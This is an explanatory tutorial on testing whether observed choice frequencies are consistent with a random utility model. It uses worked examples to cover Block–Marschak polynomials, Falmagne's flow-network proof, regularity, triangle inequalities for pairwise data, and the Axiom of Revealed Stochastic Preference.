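# Testing whether choice frequencies are consistent with a random utility model

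## What a random utility model says about choice frequencies

A random utility model explains why choices vary by assuming that, on each occasion, the chooser draws a ranking of all the options at random and picks the highest-ranked one available. All the randomness is in the ranking, so the chooser never picks a lower-ranked option by mistake.

It is well established that choices vary. *Stochastic Choice Theory*, Strzalecki's introduction to the field, notes that people who face the same choice twice reverse themselves a substantial fraction of the time, whether the trials are minutes or days apart. Different people also want different things. Economists use random utility models to describe choices among means of transport, schools and products, psychologists use them to describe judgments of perception, and a special case underlies most reward models, the learned functions that score the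 outputs of AI systems. Random utility models allow a great deal of variation, but they rule out some patterns of choice, so observed choices can refute them.

A *menu* is the set of alternatives on offer on one occasion. The *choice probability* p(x, D) is the probability that a chooser facing menu D takes alternative x. Experimenters can't observe this probability directly, so they estimate it with the *choice frequency*, the fraction of presentations of D in which x is chosen. If x is chosen in 140 of 200 presentations, the choice frequency is 0.7. The estimate becomes more accurate with more presentations. Until sampling error enters the discussion, the two terms can be used interchangeably.

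A *ranking* is a strict order of all the alternatives from best to worst, without ties. Three alternatives have six rankings, four have 24, and ten have more than 3.6 million. A random utility model attaches a probability to every ranking, and the choice probabilities follow:

p(x, D) = the total probability of all rankings that place x above everything else in D.

Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, calls a set of choice probabilities *rationalizable* if a single distribution over rankings satisfies this equation for every menu and every alternative. This definition has empirical content because one distribution that fits every menu is much harder to find than a separate distribution for each. If the distribution could change with the menu, an analyst could explain any choice frequencies. For example, if 40% of choosers took x from D, the analyst could say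 that x was the top alternative in D under 40% of the rankings for that menu.

### Utilities, rankings and ties

The name of the model comes from a different formulation, in which the chooser draws a numerical utility for each alternative and takes the alternative with the highest one. The two formulations allow the same choice probabilities, and Saito (2019) gives the short proof in *Lecture Note on the Theory of Random Utility Models*. Given random utilities, we can assign each ranking the total probability of the draws that sort the alternatives in that order. The best available alternative is the same under the utilities and the ranking, so the choice probabilities don't change. Conversely, we can turn each ranking into utilities, such as 3 for the best of three alternatives, 2 for the next and 1 for the last. Colonius (2020), in *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random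 Utility Models*, credits the underlying result to H. D. Block and the economist Jacob Marschak.

In a random utility model, choice frequencies alone carry no information about strength of preference. If 70% of a population prefers a to b, the frequencies are the same whether those people like a slightly better or much better.

The proof requires ties to have probability zero. Suppose a chooser strictly prefers a to b with probability 0.5, strictly prefers b to a with probability 0.3, and is indifferent with probability 0.2. Then a has the highest utility, alone or jointly, with probability 0.7, and b does with probability 0.5. These probabilities add up to 1.2, but the probabilities of choosing a and b from the pair must add up to 1. The excess of 0.2 is the probability of a tie. So p(x, D) can equal the probability that no alternative in D has a higher utility than x only if ties have probability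 zero.

*Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) notes that when only one choice is recorded per occasion, a random utility model must either exclude ties or include a rule for breaking them. The paper avoids the problem by treating the outcome of a choice as a set of one or more alternatives. Breaking ties with equal probability is harmless, since it amounts to dividing the probability of the tie equally among the strict rankings that could resolve it, and the result is still a distribution over rankings. A rule that may differ from menu to menu makes the model untestable, because someone who is indifferent among all the alternatives, and settles each menu in whatever way its layout suggests, maximizes utility on every occasion and can still generate any choice frequencies.

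Doignon and Saito (2022), in *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes*, note that economists use "random utility model" to mean a distribution over strict rankings, while psychologists often replace the rankings with other relations. Data that no distribution over strict rankings can reproduce may still fit one of those wider models.

### A worked example, forwards and backwards

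Suppose, for example, that 40% of a population ranks three alternatives a, b, c; 30% ranks them b, c, a; and 30% ranks them c, a, b. Each row of the table except the last gives one group's choice from each menu, and the last row gives the total shares.

| Share | Ranking | From {a, b, c} | From {a, b} | From {b, c} | From {a, c} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | a, b, c | a | a | b | a |
| 30% | b, c, a | b | b | b | c |
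| 30% | c, a, b | c | a | c | c |
| All | | a 0.4, b 0.3, c 0.3 | a 0.7, b 0.3 | b 0.7, c 0.3 | a 0.4, c 0.6 |

Most choosers take a over b, most take b over c, and most take c over a. Nobody in this population has circular preferences, and the cycle arises only when their choices are added up. It violates weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if a is chosen over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, then a is chosen over c at least half the time. Random utility does not imply that condition, as *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) observes, so a majority cycle is not evidence against the model.

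A test works backward from the last row of the table to determine whether any population could have produced it. The notation w(abc) denotes the unknown share of the population with the ranking a, b, c, and likewise for the other five rankings.

- a wins the full menu 0.4 of the time, so w(abc) + w(acb) = 0.4.
- a beats c 0.4 of the time, so w(abc) + w(acb) + w(bac) = 0.4. Subtracting the previous line leaves w(bac) = 0.
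- b wins the full menu 0.3 of the time, so w(bac) + w(bca) = 0.3 and w(bca) = 0.3.
- a beats b 0.7 of the time, so w(abc) + w(acb) + w(cab) = 0.7 and w(cab) = 0.3. Since c wins the full menu 0.3 of the time, w(cba) = 0.
- b beats c 0.7 of the time, so w(abc) + w(bac) + w(bca) = 0.7, which gives w(abc) = 0.4 and w(acb) = 0.

The shares are all nonnegative and sum to 1, so the frequencies are rationalizable, and the shares match those of the original population. If a had been chosen over c only 35% of the time, with everything else unchanged, the second step would give w(bac) = −0.05. A population share can't be negative, so no random utility model reproduces those frequencies.

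With three alternatives and all menus observed, at most one set of population shares fits the choice frequencies. Turansick explains that with four or more alternatives, quite different populations can produce identical frequencies. The test then checks only whether at least one population could produce the observed frequencies.

### One changeable chooser or many fixed ones

The example described a population whose members never change their minds. The same numbers could come from one person who has the ranking a, b, c on 40% of days and one of the other two rankings on the rest. McFadden's 1976 survey of the field, *Quantal Choice Analysis*, calls these two accounts formally equivalent because the choice probabilities are the same whether a single subject draws a new utility function on every trial or an experimenter draws people at random from a population with differing but fixed utility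 functions and offers each a single choice.

Psychologists began with a single person whose valuations change from one choice to the next. L. L. Thurstone stated the law in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) for one observer who compares stimuli in pairs and may not answer "equal". In the case McFadden takes up, the perceived values of the stimuli vary independently of one another, each normally distributed around its average. Economists, including McFadden, liked the population reading, in which preferences differ between people, because it leaves each individual perfectly consistent, as classical theory requires.

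Marschak and Block brought the idea into economics. In *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (1959, published in 1960), they asked which choice probabilities are consistent with some distribution over rankings, rather than with a particular one such as Thurstone's. According to McFadden, they found conditions for three or four alternatives. Saito reports that Jean-Claude Falmagne published the general answer in mathematical psychology in 1978, and that Salvador Barberá and Prasanta Pattanaik obtained the same result in economics in 1986 without knowing of his work.

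Frequencies pooled over people cannot show whether tastes differ between people or fluctuate within each person, but repeated observation of individuals can. Someone who faces the same menu twice will sometimes choose differently if their tastes fluctuate, but not if their tastes are fixed. When the model is applied to one person, the distribution of tastes must stay the same from trial to trial, which learning or boredom may prevent. When it is applied to a population, the people who face one menu must resemble those who face another. Data may fail the test only because the relevant condition did not hold.

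### Logit as a special case

Most applied work assumes far more than a distribution over rankings. The *logit* or *Luce model*, after R. Duncan Luce's work of 1959, gives every alternative a positive value v and sets

p(x, D) = v(x) / (the sum of v(y) over all y in D).

The odds of choosing x over y are then v(x) to v(y) whatever else is on the menu, a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. For a menu of two, the formula reduces to the *Bradley–Terry model*. With scores s(x) = log v(x), the probability of preferring x to y is 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(x) − s(y)))), a logistic function of the difference in scores.

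Block and Marschak proved that every logit model is a random utility model. One way to build the utilities is to add an independent random term to each alternative's score. McFadden reports that if all the terms share one distribution, the logit formula results exactly when that distribution is of the type he calls Weibull and later writers usually call Gumbel.

Not every random utility model is a logit model, as an example from McFadden shows. People choose between a pony and a bicycle, and half choose each. Then a second bicycle becomes available, differing from the first only in color and trim. We would expect half the people still to choose the pony and a quarter to choose each bicycle. The odds of choosing the first bicycle over the pony would then fall from 1:1 to 1:2, violating independence of irrelevant alternatives. A logit model fitted to the pairs, in which each alternative is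 chosen half the time, instead predicts a third for each of the three. A random utility model can produce the expected frequencies if half the population ranks the pony first, the other half ranks it last, and each half is evenly split over which bicycle is better.

McFadden shows that the logit formula shares this defect with every model in which choice probabilities depend only on the alternatives' average scores, including simple versions of probit (the normal-distribution counterpart of logit). Such models cannot account for two alternatives being nearly the same.

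The 40/30/30 population departs from logit even on pairs. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of choosing a over c equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c. Both of those are 7:3 here, so the odds of a over c should be 49:9, and a should win about 84% of the time, but it wins only 40%. Bradley–Terry therefore fits these data terribly, even though every chooser has stable preferences, and an analyst who took the bad fit as evidence that they had none would be wrong.

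Random utility can therefore still hold when logit is rejected. Rejecting random utility rules out logit, probit and every other model that amounts to a distribution over rankings, whatever its parameter values.

### Regularity and the shape of the model

The simplest restriction that random utility places on data is *regularity*, meaning that adding an alternative to a menu never raises the choice probability of one already there. Saito proves this by noting that any ranking that puts x on top of the larger menu also puts x on top of the smaller one, so enlarging the menu cannot add rankings that favor x. The altered example above violated regularity because a was chosen 35% of the time when c was the only other option, but 40% of the time once b was also available. The negative share measured the size of the violation.

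Regularity is necessary for consistency with random utility, but it is not sufficient when there are four or more alternatives. Random utility then implies further inequalities on the Block–Marschak polynomials, which are alternating sums of one alternative's choice probabilities over a menu and all the larger menus that contain that menu.

All the restrictions can be described together geometrically. With three alternatives, the choice probabilities from the three pairs and the full menu form a list of nine numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. If everyone in a population has the same ranking, they all make the same choice from each menu, so the list contains only zeros and ones. The six possible rankings give six such points. Any other population is a mixture of these rankings, and its point is the average of the six points, weighted by the share of people with each ranking.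 These averages form a solid with flat faces, the *random utility polytope*, whose corners are the six points. Choice probabilities are rationalizable exactly when their point belongs to this polytope. Doignon and Saito study it for any number of alternatives under the name "multiple choice polytope".

Because the polytope is convex, if two groups each conform to random utility on the same menus, any fixed mixture of them does too. The 40/30/30 population lies on the polytope's surface, since nobody in it holds three of the six rankings. In a finite sample from this population, a could easily be chosen slightly more often from the full menu than from the menu containing only a and c. The observed frequencies would then fall outside the polytope even though every chooser followed the model exactly.

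## Checking complete data with the Block–Marschak inequalities

An experimenter who has recorded choices from every menu can test for random utility using only addition and subtraction. The test calculates one number, the *Block–Marschak polynomial*, for each alternative in each menu. The choice probabilities are rationalizable if and only if none of these numbers is negative. X denotes the set of all alternatives, and n is the number of alternatives in X.

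### What the polynomials measure

Suppose that choices follow a random utility model and that the experimenter adds an alternative y to menu D. The choosers who stop taking x are those who rank x best in D but y above x, so

p(x, D) − p(x, D ∪ {y}) = the probability that x is best in D and y ranks above x.

Regularity concerns only this difference. The Block–Marschak polynomials extend the same reasoning to several added alternatives. The polynomial for alternative x in menu D is

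K(D, x) = the sum, over all menus E that contain D, of (−1)^|E∖D| p(x, E),

where |E∖D| is the number of alternatives in E but not in D. The menu D itself enters with a plus sign, menus with one extra alternative with a minus sign, menus with two extra alternatives with a plus sign, and so on up to X.

Under random utility, K(D, x) is the probability that x is best in D and everything outside D ranks above x. We can show this by inclusion–exclusion, the standard method for counting overlapping groups. The rankings that put x on top of D have total probability p(x, D). We want to remove those in which x also beats something outside D. The rankings in which x is best in D and also beats y have total probability p(x, D ∪ {y}), so we subtract this number for every outside alternative y. But that subtracts a ranking twice if x beats two outside alternatives, y and z, so we add back p(x, D ∪ {y,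 z}) for every such pair. Rankings in which x beats three outside alternatives then need a further correction, and the signs keep alternating until the menu is X. The resulting sum is K(D, x).

In those rankings, D consists of x and everything below x. With four alternatives, for example, K({a, b}, a) is the total probability of the rankings (c, d, a, b) and (d, c, a, b).

We can also go back from the polynomials to the choice probabilities:

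p(x, D) = the sum, over all menus E that contain D, of K(E, x).

If a ranking puts x on top of D, then x and everything below it form exactly one set E, and that set contains D. The formula also holds when the probabilities are not rationalizable, because it is an algebraic identity, an instance of *Möbius inversion*. Saito's proof, which follows Barberá and Pattanaik, uses the fact that the binomial coefficients for any m above zero, taken with alternating signs, add up to (1 − 1)^m = 0, so all the unwanted terms cancel.

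The table gives all twelve polynomials for the 40/30/30 population.

| Menu D | x | Calculation | K(D, x) | Rankings with this total share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | a | 0.4 | 0.4 | a, b, c and a, c, b |
| {a, b, c} | b | 0.3 | 0.3 | b, a, c and b, c, a |
| {a, b, c} | c | 0.3 | 0.3 | c, a, b and c, b, a |
| {a, b} | a | 0.7 − 0.4 | 0.3 | c, a, b |
| {a, b} | b | 0.3 − 0.3 | 0 | c, b, a |
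| {a, c} | a | 0.4 − 0.4 | 0 | b, a, c |
| {a, c} | c | 0.6 − 0.3 | 0.3 | b, c, a |
| {b, c} | b | 0.7 − 0.3 | 0.4 | a, b, c |
| {b, c} | c | 0.3 − 0.3 | 0 | a, c, b |
| {a} | a | 1 − 0.7 − 0.4 + 0.4 | 0.3 | b, c, a and c, b, a |
| {b} | b | 1 − 0.3 − 0.7 + 0.3 | 0.3 | a, c, b and c, a, b |
| {c} | c | 1 − 0.6 − 0.3 + 0.3 | 0.4 | a, b, c and b, a, c |

The six polynomials for the pairs equal the population shares of the six rankings, which were found earlier by solving the equations one at a time.

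### Why nonnegative polynomials are enough

Random utility makes every polynomial nonnegative. To accept data as consistent with random utility, a test also needs the converse, that if no polynomial is negative, some distribution over rankings reproduces all the choice probabilities. Falmagne proved this in 1978 by induction on the number of alternatives, according to the conference abstract *Random ordering models and flow polytopes*. Samuel Fiorini's *A short proof of a theorem of Falmagne* (2004) gives a shorter and clearer proof, which treats the polynomials as amounts flowing through a network. Turansick (2023) knows of no earlier use of graph theory in the study of stochastic choice.

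The network has a node for every subset of X, including X itself and the empty set. From each set D, an arrow leads to D∖{x} for every x in D, and the flow along this arrow is K(D, x). With four alternatives there are 16 nodes and 32 arrows. A path from X to the empty set removes the alternatives one at a time, and the order of removal is a ranking from best to worst. Each ranking corresponds to exactly one such path. Fiorini draws the arrows the other way, from the empty set to X, so the paths list rankings from worst to best, but nothing else changes.

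*Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) points out that if we know the population and place each ranking's share on its path, the total on each arrow is the Block–Marschak polynomial. The proof has to go the other way, from the flows to a population that produces them.

The total flow out of X is 1, because K(X, x) is just p(x, X) and these probabilities add up to 1. At every other node except the empty set, as much flows in as flows out:

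the sum over x in D of K(D, x) = the sum over y outside D of K(D ∪ {y}, y).

To prove this, we group the terms on the left-hand side by menu. Each menu E that contains D contributes, with sign (−1)^|E∖D|, the probability that the chooser takes something in D from E. This is 1 minus the probability of taking something in E but outside D. The ones cancel because half of the menus containing D have an even number of extra alternatives and half have an odd number. For each y outside D, this leaves the sum of p(y, E) over the menus E that contain both D and y, with sign −(−1)^|E∖D|. Counting the extra alternatives from D ∪ {y} instead of D gives one fewer, which cancels the leading minus sign, so the sum equals K(D ∪ {y}, y).

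This calculation uses only the fact that the probabilities from each menu add up to 1. Inflow therefore equals outflow for any data, including data that no random utility model can reproduce. Data are inconsistent with a random utility model only if some of the flows are negative.

Suppose none of the flows is negative. Imagine a traveler who starts at X and, at each node, picks an arrow with probability proportional to its flow. She crosses each arrow with probability equal to its flow. This is true at X because the flows out of X add to 1. At any later node D, she arrives with probability equal to the total inflow, which equals the total outflow, so she crosses the arrow for x with probability K(D, x).

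The traveler's path is a random ranking, so we have built a random utility model. We still have to check that it fits the data. The traveler ranks x best in D exactly when she removes x from some set E that still contains all of D. She removes x only once, so the probability that she ranks x best in D is the sum of K(E, x) over all E containing D. By the inversion formula, this sum equals p(x, D), so the model reproduces the choice probabilities from every menu.

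In the 40/30/30 example, the traveler removes a first with probability 0.4 and arrives at {b, c}. The flow from there is 0.4 through the arrow for b and zero through the arrow for c, so she always removes b next. The ranking a, b, c therefore gets probability 0.4, and a, c, b gets probability zero.

Instead of the traveler argument, Doignon and Saito use a general theorem of Gallai and of Ford and Fulkerson, by which any nonnegative flow of this kind is a weighted average of paths. The traveler argument has the advantage of giving an explicit formula for the share of each ranking. If every polynomial is strictly positive, the traveler can take any path, so every ranking has a positive share. This agrees with Li's *An Axiomatization of Stochastic Utility* (2021), which shows that a random utility model giving every ranking positive probability exists exactly when all the polynomials are positive.

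Sources differ slightly on who proved which part of the theorem. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) gives the usual account, in which Block and Marschak proved that the inequalities are necessary and Falmagne proved that they are sufficient. According to Doignon and Saito, Block and Marschak proved necessity only for menus of two alternatives, and Falmagne extended the result to all other menus. Doignon and Saito describe the 1986 proof by Barberá and Pattanaik as similar to Falmagne's, and also mention Monderer's 1992 proof, which uses a result from game theory.

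### Where regularity is enough and where it is not

McClellon (2015), in *Non-Additive Random Utility Functions*, writes out the inequalities for three alternatives x, y and z. Those for x are:

- p(x, X) ≥ 0
- p(x, {x, y}) − p(x, X) ≥ 0
- p(x, {x, z}) − p(x, X) ≥ 0
- 1 − p(x, {x, y}) − p(x, {x, z}) + p(x, X) ≥ 0

The first inequality holds for any probabilities. The second and third are the regularity conditions. The fourth follows from regularity. Its left-hand side is the flow out of the node {x} in the network, which equals the flow in, K({x, y}, y) + K({x, z}, z), and regularity makes both terms nonnegative. With three alternatives, it is therefore enough to check regularity, a result that Li credits to Block and Marschak.

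With four alternatives it is not. Consider the following choice probabilities, in which every pair splits evenly.

| Menu | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {a, b, c} | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | – |
| {a, b, d} | 0.4 | 0.3 | – | 0.3 |
| {a, c, d} | 1/3 | – | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| {b, c, d} | – | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| {a, b, c, d} | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Regularity holds throughout. Each alternative has its highest probability in the pairs, and no probability rises from a triple to the full menu. But

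K({a, b}, a) = 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.2 = −0.1,

so no random utility model can produce these numbers.

Adding c to {a, b} lowers the share of a from 50% to 40%, so 10% of people rank a above b but below c. Adding d instead has the same effect, so 10% rank a above b but below d. So at most 20% of people can switch away from a when both c and d are added, and its share in the full menu should be at least 30%. Its actual share is 20%, which contradicts the random utility model.

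McClellon reports another reading of the inequality, from Gul and Pesendorfer, that adding a new alternative can't lower a's share more in a larger menu than in a smaller one. This is because anyone who would switch from a to d with c on the menu would also switch without it. In the table, adding d lowers a's share by 0.1 when the menu is {a, b} but by 0.2 when it is {a, b, c}.

Regularity doesn't detect this violation because it only requires sums of Block–Marschak polynomials to be nonnegative. The drop in a's probability from {a, b} to {a, b, c} equals K({a, b}, a) + K({a, b, d}, a), which is −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1, so regularity holds here even though the first term is negative. The same data contain two smaller violations, since K({a, c}, a) and K({a, d}, a) are both 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.333 + 0.2, or about −0.033.

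Changing only the choice frequencies for the full menu can make the data consistent with a random utility model. If a gets 0.3, b gets 0.25, and c and d get 0.225 each, all 32 polynomials are nonnegative and K({a, b}, a) is exactly zero. The traveler's path probabilities then give a population of rankings that fits the data. For example, she follows the ranking a, b, c, d with probability 1/24, because she removes a first with probability 0.3, then b from {b, c, d} with probability (1/12)/0.3, and then c from {c, d} with probability 1/2.

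With more alternatives, the conditions beyond regularity become harder to put into words. For five alternatives, K({a, b}, a) combines the probabilities of choosing a from one pair, three triples, three menus of four and the full menu. McClellon helps explain what these conditions add by proving that choice probabilities satisfy regularity exactly when a *capacity* on the rankings can reproduce them. A capacity gives every set of rankings a weight between 0 and 1, and a set never weighs less than a set it contains, but the weights need not add up as population shares do. Two sets with no rankings in common might weigh 0.2 each and 0.5 together.

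The remaining inequalities bring the weights closer to ordinary probabilities. A capacity is *monotone of order k* if the weight of the union of any k sets is at least what inclusion–exclusion would give. McClellon shows that if a capacity monotone of order k reproduces the data, the Block–Marschak inequality must hold for every menu that leaves out k alternatives. He also shows that a capacity monotone of order n − 2 can reproduce the data only if a probability distribution over rankings can too. So complete choice data can't distinguish a probability distribution from a *belief function*, which is a capacity that is monotone of every order but need not be additive.

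### The number of inequalities

Each alternative belongs to 2^(n−1) menus, counting the menu that contains nothing else, so there are n·2^(n−1) Block–Marschak inequalities. Doignon and Saito credit Reinhard Suck and Fiorini with showing which of them we can drop. With three or more alternatives, the inequality for (D, x) is needed if D has at least two alternatives and at most n − 1. The others are redundant, and conservation of flow shows why:

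- For a menu with a single alternative, K({x}, x) is the whole flow out of the node {x}. It equals the sum of the flows into that node, which are polynomials for pairs.
- For the full menu, K(X, x) is the whole flow into the node X∖{x}. It equals the sum of the flows out, which are polynomials for a menu of n − 1 alternatives.

This removes 2n inequalities and leaves 2n(2^(n−2) − 1).

| Alternatives | Menus of two or more | All inequalities | Inequalities needed | Rankings |
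|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 11 | 32 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 26 | 80 | 70 | 120 |
| 6 | 57 | 192 | 180 | 720 |
| 10 | 1,013 | 5,120 | 5,100 | 3,628,800 |

We can't shorten the list any further. Kono, Saito and Sandroni (2023), in *Axiomatization of Random Utility Model with Unobservable Alternatives*, prove that for each remaining inequality there are choice probabilities that violate it and satisfy all the others. If we keep the pair and triple probabilities from the four-alternative example and set the full-menu probabilities to 0.28 for a, 0.26 for b, and 0.23 each for c and d, then K({a, b}, a) is −0.02 and the other 31 polynomials are positive. A test that left out this inequality would wrongly accept the data.

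The only equations random utility imposes on complete data are that each menu's probabilities add up to 1. With four alternatives, 17 of the probabilities can vary freely: one for each of the six pairs, two for each of the four triples, and three for the full menu. Doignon and Saito's formula for the dimension of the random utility polytope, 2^(n−1)(n − 2) + 1, also gives 17. The polytope therefore has an interior, and if all the polynomials are positive, any small enough change in the probabilities leaves the data rationalizable. A logit model has only three free parameters for the same 17 probabilities, so if it fits the data exactly, almost any small change means it no longer does.

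### Running the check

It is possible to calculate each polynomial directly from its definition, but repeated subtraction is faster and leaves less room for mistakes with signs.

1. Set p(x, {x}) = 1 for every alternative x, and check that the choice frequencies from every other menu add up to 1.
2. For one alternative x, list p(x, D) for all the menus D that contain x.
3. Take the other alternatives one at a time. For each such y, go through the menus D that contain x but not y, and subtract the current entry for D ∪ {y} from the current entry for D. After the last alternative, the entries are the polynomials K(D, x).
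4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other alternative.
5. Check that inflow equals outflow at every node other than X and the empty set. Since this holds for any complete data, a discrepancy means an error in the arithmetic or in the frequencies.
6. Look at the polynomials for menus of two to n − 1 alternatives. If none is negative, the frequencies are rationalizable, and the traveler's rule gives a population that produces them. If any is negative, no such population exists.

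For alternative a in the 40/30/30 example, the list starts as 1 for {a}, 0.7 for {a, b}, 0.4 for {a, c} and 0.4 for {a, b, c}. Taking b first changes the entry for {a} to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and the entry for {a, c} to 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. Taking c next changes the entry for {a} to 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 and the entry for {a, b} to 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The final entries match the first table.

Under random utility, each subtraction in step 3 keeps only the rankings in which y is above x. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (Chang, Saito and Zhu, 2026) uses the structure behind this shortcut to speed up much larger calculations. For each alternative, the matrix that turns choice probabilities into polynomials is a Kronecker product of n − 1 copies of one 2 × 2 matrix, so a computer can handle the other alternatives one at a time, much as in the fast Fourier transform.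 With ten alternatives, the procedure takes 23,040 subtractions, while the polynomials written out in full have 196,830 terms.

A negative polynomial also shows where the data conflict with the model. In the four-alternative counterexample, the flow into the node {a, b} is 0.1, so 10% of people should rank c and d in the top two. But K({a, b}, b) is 0.2, so 20% should rank c and d in the top two and also rank b above a. These values are calculated from the choice frequencies for {a, b}, {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and the full menu, so an experimenter who suspects a recording error, or a difference between the groups of people who faced different menus, can check those four menus first.

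The arithmetic is manageable even for ten alternatives, but collecting complete data may not be feasible. It would require presenting 1,013 menus, each often enough to estimate its choice probabilities.

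## Collecting the data and testing when some menus are missing

Most experimenters can present only some of the menus, and many analysts work with data that someone else collected. Whether such data can refute random utility depends on which menus the data cover and whether each choice is recorded with its menu.

| Data | What can contradict random utility |
|---|---|
| Choices from one menu | Nothing |
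| Full rankings of one fixed set of alternatives | Nothing |
| Totals of menus shown and of alternatives chosen, without the link between them | Nothing, as long as the totals are possible at all |
| Choices from every pair | A violated triangle inequality or, with six or more alternatives, one of many further inequalities |
| Choices from every menu | A negative Block–Marschak polynomial |

Any frequencies from a single menu fit the model, because we can assign each alternative's share to people who rank it first. Full rankings of one fixed set also fit, because their observed shares are a distribution over rankings. If an analyst uses these rankings to work out what each person would choose from smaller menus, the resulting frequencies will pass every test. The model is testable only if people actually choose from the smaller menus.

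Retail data often don't record which menu each buyer chose from. A chain may know only how often each assortment was on its shelves and how much of each product it sold. Azrieli and Rehbeck (2025), in *Marginal stochastic choice*, prove that random utility then requires only that, for every set of products, the set's share of purchases is at least the share of occasions on which nothing outside the set was available. This holds however buyers choose, because they can only buy what is available. Suppose that buyers face the three pairs from {a, b, c} equally often, and that every buyer takes a over b, b over c and c over a. Each product gets a third of the sales. A population spread evenly over the six rankings would produce the same totals, so nobody could detect the circular choices from them. Even logit models fit essentially any totals that meet the availability requirement.

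### Choices from pairs

Pairs are much cheaper to collect than complete data. Five alternatives have only 10 pairs, and ten have only 45. Regularity says nothing about pairs, because no pair contains another. The simplest restriction is instead the *triangle inequality*, which applies to any three alternatives:

p(a over b) + p(b over c) + p(c over a) ≤ 2.

A ranking can satisfy at most two of the statements "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a", because all three together form a cycle. The left-hand side is the average number of these statements that a randomly drawn ranking satisfies, so it can't exceed 2. The same argument for the reversed cycle shows that the sum must be at least 1.

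In the 40/30/30 population, the sum is 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2, which is the most the triangle inequality allows. The majority cycle reaches this limit because each of the three rankings in the population agrees with exactly two of the statements. In the altered version, where a beats c only 35% of the time, the sum is 2.05, so the pairs alone are enough to refute the model. In general, a majority cycle among three alternatives is consistent with random utility as long as the three majorities average no more than two thirds.

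Data can satisfy this condition even when they fail much stricter ones. *Is Complexity the Problem?* reports an experiment by Clithero in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that matched the first two figures would predict about 88% for the third. But the triangle sum is only 0.84 + 0.58 + 0.39 = 1.81. The frequencies fit a population in which 39% of people like Fruit Snacks best, 58% like them least, and 3% rank them between the two chocolates.

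With up to five alternatives, pairwise probabilities are rationalizable exactly when they satisfy all the triangle inequalities. Stoye (2019), in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*, credits this result to Dridi. With six alternatives, the inequalities are no longer sufficient. Suppose the alternatives form three pairs, x₁ and y₁, x₂ and y₂, and x₃ and y₃. Each x beats its own partner half the time and never beats the y of another pair. Any two x's split evenly, and so do any two y's. All 40 triangle inequalities hold. But if a ranking puts x₁ over y₁ and x₂ over y₂, then whichever of x₁ and x₂ is higher also beats the other's partner, which never happens. Each ranking can therefore put at most one x over its own partner, so the three probabilities of an x beating its partner would have to add up to at most 1, but they add up to 1.5.

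The set of all rationalizable pairwise probabilities is the *linear ordering polytope*, the random utility polytope's counterpart for pairs. A complete test would check one inequality for each of its faces. *Linear ordering polytope*, part of SMAPO's online library of polytope descriptions, gives the number of faces.

| Alternatives | Pairs | Triangle inequalities | Faces of the polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
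| 6 | 15 | 40 | 910 |
| 7 | 21 | 70 | 87,472 |
| 8 | 28 | 112 | 488,875,156 (conjectured) |

For six alternatives, 30 of the 910 faces require probabilities to be nonnegative, 40 are triangle inequalities, and 840 are neither. Researchers have looked for a general pattern since the 1980s. *A necessary but insufficient condition for the stochastic binary choice problem* derives a "diagonal inequality" that generalizes earlier conditions by Cohen and Falmagne, and shows by example that it still isn't sufficient. The November 2025 version of *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* reports that complete lists are still available only for up to seven alternatives. In *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows*, Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues (2017) explain that a manageable list for every number of alternatives may not exist because a closely related optimization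 problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all large cases efficiently.

Introducing extra unknowns avoids the need to check every inequality. In the network of sets used to prove Falmagne's theorem, p(x over y) is the sum of the flows for x out of every set that contains both x and y. Pairwise data are therefore rationalizable exactly when some nonnegative flow through the network gives the observed p(x over y) for every pair. For eight alternatives, a computer searches for the values of 1,024 flows instead of checking nearly half a billion inequalities.

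### Any collection of menus

An experimenter may have all the pairs and one large menu, or only the assortments that a shop happened to stock. McFadden and Richter found a condition that covers every such collection, the *Axiom of Revealed Stochastic Preference*. It uses the idea of a *trial*, which consists of an observed menu and some of the alternatives on it. A chooser passes the trial by taking one of those alternatives. The axiom requires that, for every finite list of trials,

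the sum of the probabilities of passing each trial ≤ the largest number of trials on the list that any single ranking passes.

The list may include the same trial more than once.

The triangle inequality comes from three trials: choosing a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c}. Any ranking produces at most two of these choices, so in a random utility model their probabilities can't add up to more than 2.

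Two trials are enough to derive regularity. The first is choosing x from the menu D ∪ {y}, and the second is choosing anything except x from D. A ranking that passes the first puts x at the top of D ∪ {y}, and therefore at the top of D, so it fails the second. Since no ranking passes both, p(x, D ∪ {y}) + 1 − p(x, D) ≤ 1, which simplifies to regularity, p(x, D ∪ {y}) ≤ p(x, D).

The choice probabilities for the three couples also violate the axiom. The list has nine trials, three for choosing an x over its own partner and six for choosing a y over an x from another couple. A ranking that passes two of the x trials fails at least one y trial, and a ranking that passes all three x trials fails at least three y trials. So no ranking passes more than seven trials, but the probabilities add up to 1.5 + 6 = 7.5.

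Random utility implies the axiom because the sum of the probabilities is the average number of trials that a randomly drawn ranking passes, and an average can't exceed the maximum. Stoye proves the converse in one paragraph, using the geometry of the random utility polytope. If the observed probabilities lie outside the polytope, a flat surface separates them from it, which means we can attach a weight to each menu and alternative so that the weighted sum of the observed probabilities is higher than the weighted sum for any single ranking.

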